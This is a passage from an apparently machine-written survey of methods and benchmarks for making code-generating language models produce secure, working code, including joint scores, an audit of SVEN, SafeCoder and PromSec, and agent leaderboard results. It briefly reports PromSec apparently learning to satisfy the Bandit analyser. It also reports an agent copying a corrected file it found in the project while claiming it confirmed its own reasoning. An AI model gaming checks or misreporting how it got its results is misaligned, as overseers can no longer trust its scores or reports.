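The version with the pasted name returns the whole table and fails the second test. A function that always returns an empty list passes the second test but fails the first, so the two tests together also catch code that is secure only because it does nothing. Some flaws that have no visible symptoms are just as easy to test for. To detect ECB encryption, for instance, a test can encrypt two identical blocks and check whether the results match.

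However, someone has to devise an attack for every task, and passing shows only that this attack failed. A function that rejects that one hostile string but pastes every other name into its query would pass both tests above.

SecCoderX's results depend on how the code is scored. CyberSecEval uses static rules to find insecure patterns, and Wu and colleagues' version also uses Gemini to estimate whether the code works. On that benchmark, SecCoderX raised the three models' joint scores by 4.9, 3.0 and 5.3 percentage points. The other benchmark, CWEval, runs the code to test both function and security. On CWEval, the scores changed by −0.9, +3.9 and +1.4 points. The benchmark has 119 tasks, so a change of 1.4 points is less than two tasks.

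## Measuring security and working code together

Training can make a model's code look more secure by breaking it, so a security score alone can't show that a remedy has worked. The joint score is the share of outputs that are both functionally correct and secure, measured on tasks where the flaw could occur. If the joint score rises and performance on ordinary programming tasks doesn't fall, the remedy has removed an inherited flaw without erasing capability.

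### What separate scores leave out

Suppose training raises the secure share of a model's output from 60% to 90%, while the working share falls from 80% to 50%. These figures don't settle what happened to the joint score, which depends on how far the secure outputs and the working outputs are the same ones. If $s$ is the secure share and $f$ the working share, the joint score $j$ can lie anywhere in the range

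$$\max(0,\; s+f-1) \;\le\; j \;\le\; \min(s, f)$$

Before training, 80 of every 100 outputs work and 40 are insecure. At least 40 are both working and secure, because no more than 40 of the 80 working outputs can be insecure. At most 60 can be both, because only 60 are secure.

| | Secure | Working | Lowest joint score | If the two are unrelated | Highest joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 80% | 40% | 48% | 60% |
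| After training | 90% | 50% | 40% | 45% | 50% |

The joint score could have risen by 10 points or fallen by 20. The share of working code that is secure rises in every case, from at most 75% to at least 80%, so a developer who reported only that figure could present a fall in the joint score as an improvement.

Wang and colleagues, who developed SecVecCoder, tested a rival method called DeepGuard on StarCoder2 3B. DeepGuard trains extra modules that guide a model's choice of tokens while it writes. The share of secure code rose from 68% to 99%, but the share of working code fell from 89% to 60%. The joint score fell slightly, from 61.2% to 59.5%.

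A joint score penalizes broken and vulnerable code equally. Programmers usually notice when code crashes, but a vulnerability can go into use unnoticed, so someone might reasonably prefer the model after training even at the same joint score. But, as Wu and colleagues argue, secure code has little value if developers reject it because it doesn't work.

Researchers often sample $n$ answers per task and report secure-pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is both working and secure. If $m$ of the $n$ answers qualify, the estimate is

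$$1 - \binom{n-m}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If 30 out of 100 answers are good, the chance of getting at least one good answer is 30% with one attempt and about 98% with ten. The ten-attempt figure overstates how useful the answers are, because a programmer still has to work out which ones are secure. The joint scores in this section are therefore for single attempts.

The requirement about ordinary tasks needs a separate test. Wu and colleagues used HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with stricter tests, and measured how many problems each model solved at the first attempt:

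| Model | Original | SafeCoder | ProSec | SecCoderX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 26.0% | 34.9% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 75.0% | 54.3% | 68.8% | 77.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 79.9% | 62.1% | 59.5% | 82.7% |

SafeCoder raised the weakest model's score but lowered the other two by around 20 points each. SecCoderX, the reinforcement learning method, raised all three scores and the average joint scores, so it meets both requirements here, though only by a few points. Its results were less even with ten attempts per problem, where the larger Qwen model's score fell from 92.7% to 90.9%.

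### How the benchmarks work

SVEN's and SafeCoder's developers originally measured security on one set of tasks and function on another. The two percentages therefore describe different programs, and even the range above doesn't apply. *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (Fu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) introduced the CodeGuard+ benchmark, which scores both on the same output. Each task gives the model a description and the beginning of a program, for example one that deletes a user's email address from a database. Unit tests check whether the finished code works, and a CodeQL query checks for the weakness that the task is likely to provoke.

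On CodeGuard+, SVEN's secure prefix lowered the share of working code by 6.94%, and its joint score for security and working code was 36.3%. The same base model scored 51.25% with constrained decoding, which restricts what the model can write without further training.

*BAXBENCH* (2025) sets larger tasks, partly because the best models already solved more than 92% of HumanEval. The model has to write a complete backend, the part of a web application that runs on a server and answers requests. The 392 tasks cover 28 applications, each in 14 programming frameworks. The benchmark uses functional tests to check that the application does its job, then runs prepared attacks against it. This can reveal some weaknesses that an analyser would miss, though an application can still have a weakness that none of the attacks covers.

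SusVibes, from *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), tests models on 186 requests for new features in existing open-source projects. Human programmers had introduced a vulnerability when they first implemented each one. A coding agent, a model that can read files, run commands and edit code by itself, receives the request and the project. With Claude 4 Sonnet, an agent called SWE-Agent produced working code for 57% of the requests, but only 11.8% of its solutions were secure. *SecureVibeBench* takes a similar approach with 105 C and C++ tasks from 41 projects, and agents struggled there too.

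Like the Copilot study of old vulnerabilities, SusVibes deliberately uses only tasks for which people had written insecure code, so its scores don't estimate how much of an agent's everyday code is insecure.

### Results for current models

Endor Labs, a company that sells security tools, runs an extended version of SusVibes with 200 tasks and publishes the results in its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*. An agent's solution counts as secure only if it passes both the project's functional tests and the hidden security tests that came with the original fix, so the security score measures whether code is both working and secure.

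One task shows why the functional tests aren't enough. Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices, has to let its owner read an error log. The original code served the log as an ordinary file, which bypassed the login check, so anyone on the network could read it. A test that only requests the log would still pass. Compagna (2026) reports in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was the only model to solve this task securely. It identified that files served this way skip the login check.

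These results are from the second half of 2026, except for Claude Fable 5, which came out in June. Haynes (2026) compares most of them in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*. The newest figures come from Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*.

| Model | Agent software | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
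|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Code | 64.8% | 36.9% | 57% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 67.6% | 20.1% | 30% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | 60.3% | 19.6% | 32% |

Models have improved a lot. On the same leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4 with SWE-Agent had a joint score of 7.8% in February 2026. But 89 of Fable 5.1's 156 working solutions were still insecure. Haynes points out that a reviewer can't find the 67 secure ones without reading all 156. At half an hour each and $100 an hour, the review would cost about $7,800, while the whole run cost $672.

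Small differences at the top of the table mean little, because each agent attempted each task only once. The percentages imply that Endor Labs scored about 179 tasks, after leaving out those with unreasonably strict security tests. The gap between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 would then be a single task.

Endor Labs removed 63 of Fable 5.2's solutions because the model had recalled the project's own fix from its training data, so its lower figure for working code doesn't mean it has become a worse programmer. The model inherited these corrections in the same way that models inherit flaws. Recalling a fix is useful to someone working on that project, but it doesn't show how the model would handle a new one. The removals also make the 57% hard to interpret, since removing a recalled solution that worked but was insecure raises the secure share.

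Recall affected earlier results too. With recalled solutions included, Opus 5's joint score was 46.4%, higher than Fable 5.1's 41.3%. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) describes a model that reproduced comments from the original fix word for word, although nothing in its task contained them. Another agent found a corrected copy of the code elsewhere in the project's folders, said it confirmed what the agent had already worked out, and reproduced it character for character.

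The scoring had errors. In one task from Pillow, an image-processing library, the scoring program allowed up to three failed tests. It counted two failures and passed the solution as secure, but one of those failures was on the task's only security test. Endor Labs has since changed its method.

### The January 2026 audit

In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) retested SVEN, SafeCoder and a third method, PromSec. PromSec prompts GPT-3.5 for code and runs an analyser on the result. If the analyser finds a problem, a separate network repairs the code, and PromSec turns the repaired version into a new prompt. It repeats this until the analyser finds no more problems or it reaches a limit.

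The researchers first tested each method as its developers had, but with altered comments in the prompts. For one alteration, they reversed the security advice, changing "validate inputs" to "disable input validation". For another, they rewrote instructions as a beginner's questions. The secure share of SVEN's code started at 93.7% and fell by 13 points with reversed advice and nine with beginner's questions. SafeCoder's started at 89.0% and fell by eight and three points, respectively. PromSec's rose with every alteration, by up to ten points when the researchers added useless code. Tessa and colleagues suspected that PromSec had learned to satisfy Bandit, the only analyser scoring it.

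They then used a benchmark called CodeSecEval, whose unit tests check function and security together. The last three columns give joint scores:

| Method | No flaw found by CodeQL | Doesn't run correctly | Normal prompts | Reversed advice | Beginner's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% | 46.0% | 5.8% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 37.0% | 3.0% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 60.0% | 13.3% | 3.1% | 4.8% |

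All percentages are shares of the outputs the researchers requested. The range formula gives a minimum for how much of the "secure" code was broken. SVEN produced code for 79.4% of requests. Since 66.3% passed CodeQL and 46.0% didn't run correctly, at least 32.9% must have passed CodeQL without running correctly, which is about half of everything CodeQL passed. The same calculation gives at least 44% for SafeCoder and 59% for PromSec.

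In one example, PromSec had to write a function that reads data from a web request. Its code wrongly treated the request as a simple dictionary, so the function crashed. CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o all rated the code secure. In another example, PromSec wrote a sound script for generating an encryption key but left out the function the task required, so the tests had nothing to call.

Tessa and colleagues also report a stricter "consensus" score, which is supposed to count an output only if it passes the analysers, GPT-4o's review and the unit tests. With normal prompts, the score is 7.0% for SVEN, 10.2% for SafeCoder and 15.5% for PromSec. These scores can't be right, because they are higher than the unit-test results for all three methods, and every output counted should have passed the unit tests. The unit-test results are the better guide. For SVEN and SafeCoder, the consensus scores almost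 exactly match the share of outputs that GPT-4o approved.

The methods' developers have a good response to part of this criticism. The audit doesn't report joint scores for the same models without SVEN or SafeCoder, so it can't show that these methods broke the code. The models were also weak to begin with. The largest CodeGen model in the audit solved 18.6% of HumanEval problems at the first attempt without SVEN and 16.9% with it, so most of its failures would probably have happened anyway. Wang and colleagues did test the original models on CodeGuard+, and found that SafeCoder raised the joint score of all six models and SVEN raised it for five.

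They could also object to the reversed advice. A comment that says to disable input validation is a request for insecure code, and a model that follows it is doing what the user asked. The beginner's questions are a fairer test of whether the protection holds up under ordinary changes in wording. SafeCoder lost only three points of security on those questions in its developers' own test, but on CodeSecEval it returned code for fewer than half of them.

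For every method, at least 44% of the code that CodeQL passed was broken. Whatever the cause, a high security score from an analyser is therefore a poor measure of how much usable secure code a method produces.

### Asking for secure code

The easiest alternative to training is to ask the model for secure code or have it review its own work. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of prompt with fine-tuning. The researchers gave five models, including GPT-5, ten unfinished programs in each of four languages, with each program likely to lead to a different weakness. Fine-tuning removed the most weaknesses, but every method eliminated SQL injection.

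A model that improves this much when asked already had the skill. It had learned from its demonstrations both to paste a name into a query and to use a placeholder, and the prompt determined which one it wrote. Training that produces the same improvement changes what the model writes by default, which is still useful because programmers often forget to ask for secure code. To show that training taught the model something new, researchers would have to compare it with the original model when the original is asked for secure code, which Wang and colleagues did not do.

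Models found it harder to fix other weaknesses, namely improper input checks and missing limits on how often a user can make requests. Some fixes also introduced new weaknesses, often in code the models had added to clean input. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues judged the results with CodeQL, so broken code could have counted as fixed here too.

A prompt can affect the security of generated code without mentioning security. Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?*, wrote four versions of the request for each of 165 Python tasks, from an expert's precise specification to a novice's vague and sometimes contradictory one. They kept the lengths similar and left out any security advice. The vaguer the request, the more often models wrote insecure code. Asking the models to reason step by step or correct their own answers reduced the problem.

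Models seem to fix insecure code better when a separate tool finds the flaws. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues cite an experiment in which models that looked for and repaired weaknesses in their own code reduced vulnerabilities by up to 28%. In another study, Copilot Chat fixed up to 55.5% of weaknesses when researchers gave it an analyser's warnings. Both figures are best cases from different models and tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

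Prompting has achieved much less in whole projects. In a conference presentation of SusVibes, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that hints about the likely type of weakness raised security by only about three percentage points and lowered the share of working code by as much as seven. This held whether the agent chose the type itself or the researchers supplied the correct one. Endor Labs already tells every agent to follow security best practices, so its results show what models do after a general request for secure code.

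However, a poor response to a hint doesn't prove that the model lacks the skill. *Claude Fable 5* (Compagna, 2026) reports a joint score of 19.0% for that model with Claude Code. A week later, *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026) reported 29% with different agent software, Cursor. The model was the same, so it must have been capable of more secure code than it wrote in the first test. A hint that a project is at risk of injection also doesn't identify which of its hundreds of files lets the hostile input through.

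### Comparing the remedies

The table below gives changes in percentage points unless otherwise noted. "No evidence" means that none of the studies discussed here tested the method on insecure code in that way.

| Remedy | Security | Working code | Weakness types missing from training | Altered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 45% fewer security warnings | −1 | No evidence | No evidence |
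| Reweighting | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| Labels (SVEN's prefix) | +4 to +19 | −15 to +4 | Joint score +1 to +22 | Security −2 to −13 |
| Penalty on flawed tokens (SafeCoder) | +12 to +19 | −7 to +2 | No clean test | Security −2 to −8 |
| Preference training (SecVecCoder) | 0 to +23 | −4 to +16 | Joint score +2 to +39 | No evidence |
| Reinforcement learning (SecCoderX) | +5 to +8 | −1 to +2 | No evidence | No evidence |
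| Prompting (hints in SusVibes) | About +3 | Down by up to 7 | Doesn't apply | More insecure code after vague requests |

Only the rows for SVEN, SafeCoder and SecVecCoder are directly comparable, because Wang and colleagues tested all three on the same six models and tasks. There is no clean test of SafeCoder on new weakness types because its training data already covered most of them. SVEN is used here to represent labels because Korbak and colleagues didn't test labels or reweighting on vulnerabilities.

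Including ProSec would make the preference training row look much worse. In Wu and colleagues' tests, ProSec lowered the average share of working code by 19 to 29 percentage points. The SecCoderX figures come from the same tests, which relied partly on a language model to judge whether code worked, so the results for ProSec and SecCoderX can't be compared directly with those from CodeGuard+.

The filtering figure counts an analyser's warnings across more than half a million functions, many of which may not work. The SusVibes security figure counts only working code, which makes it harder to raise. The altered-prompt figures for SVEN and SafeCoder come from the audit's analyser scores on older models, so subtracting them from the gains in the same row would be meaningless.
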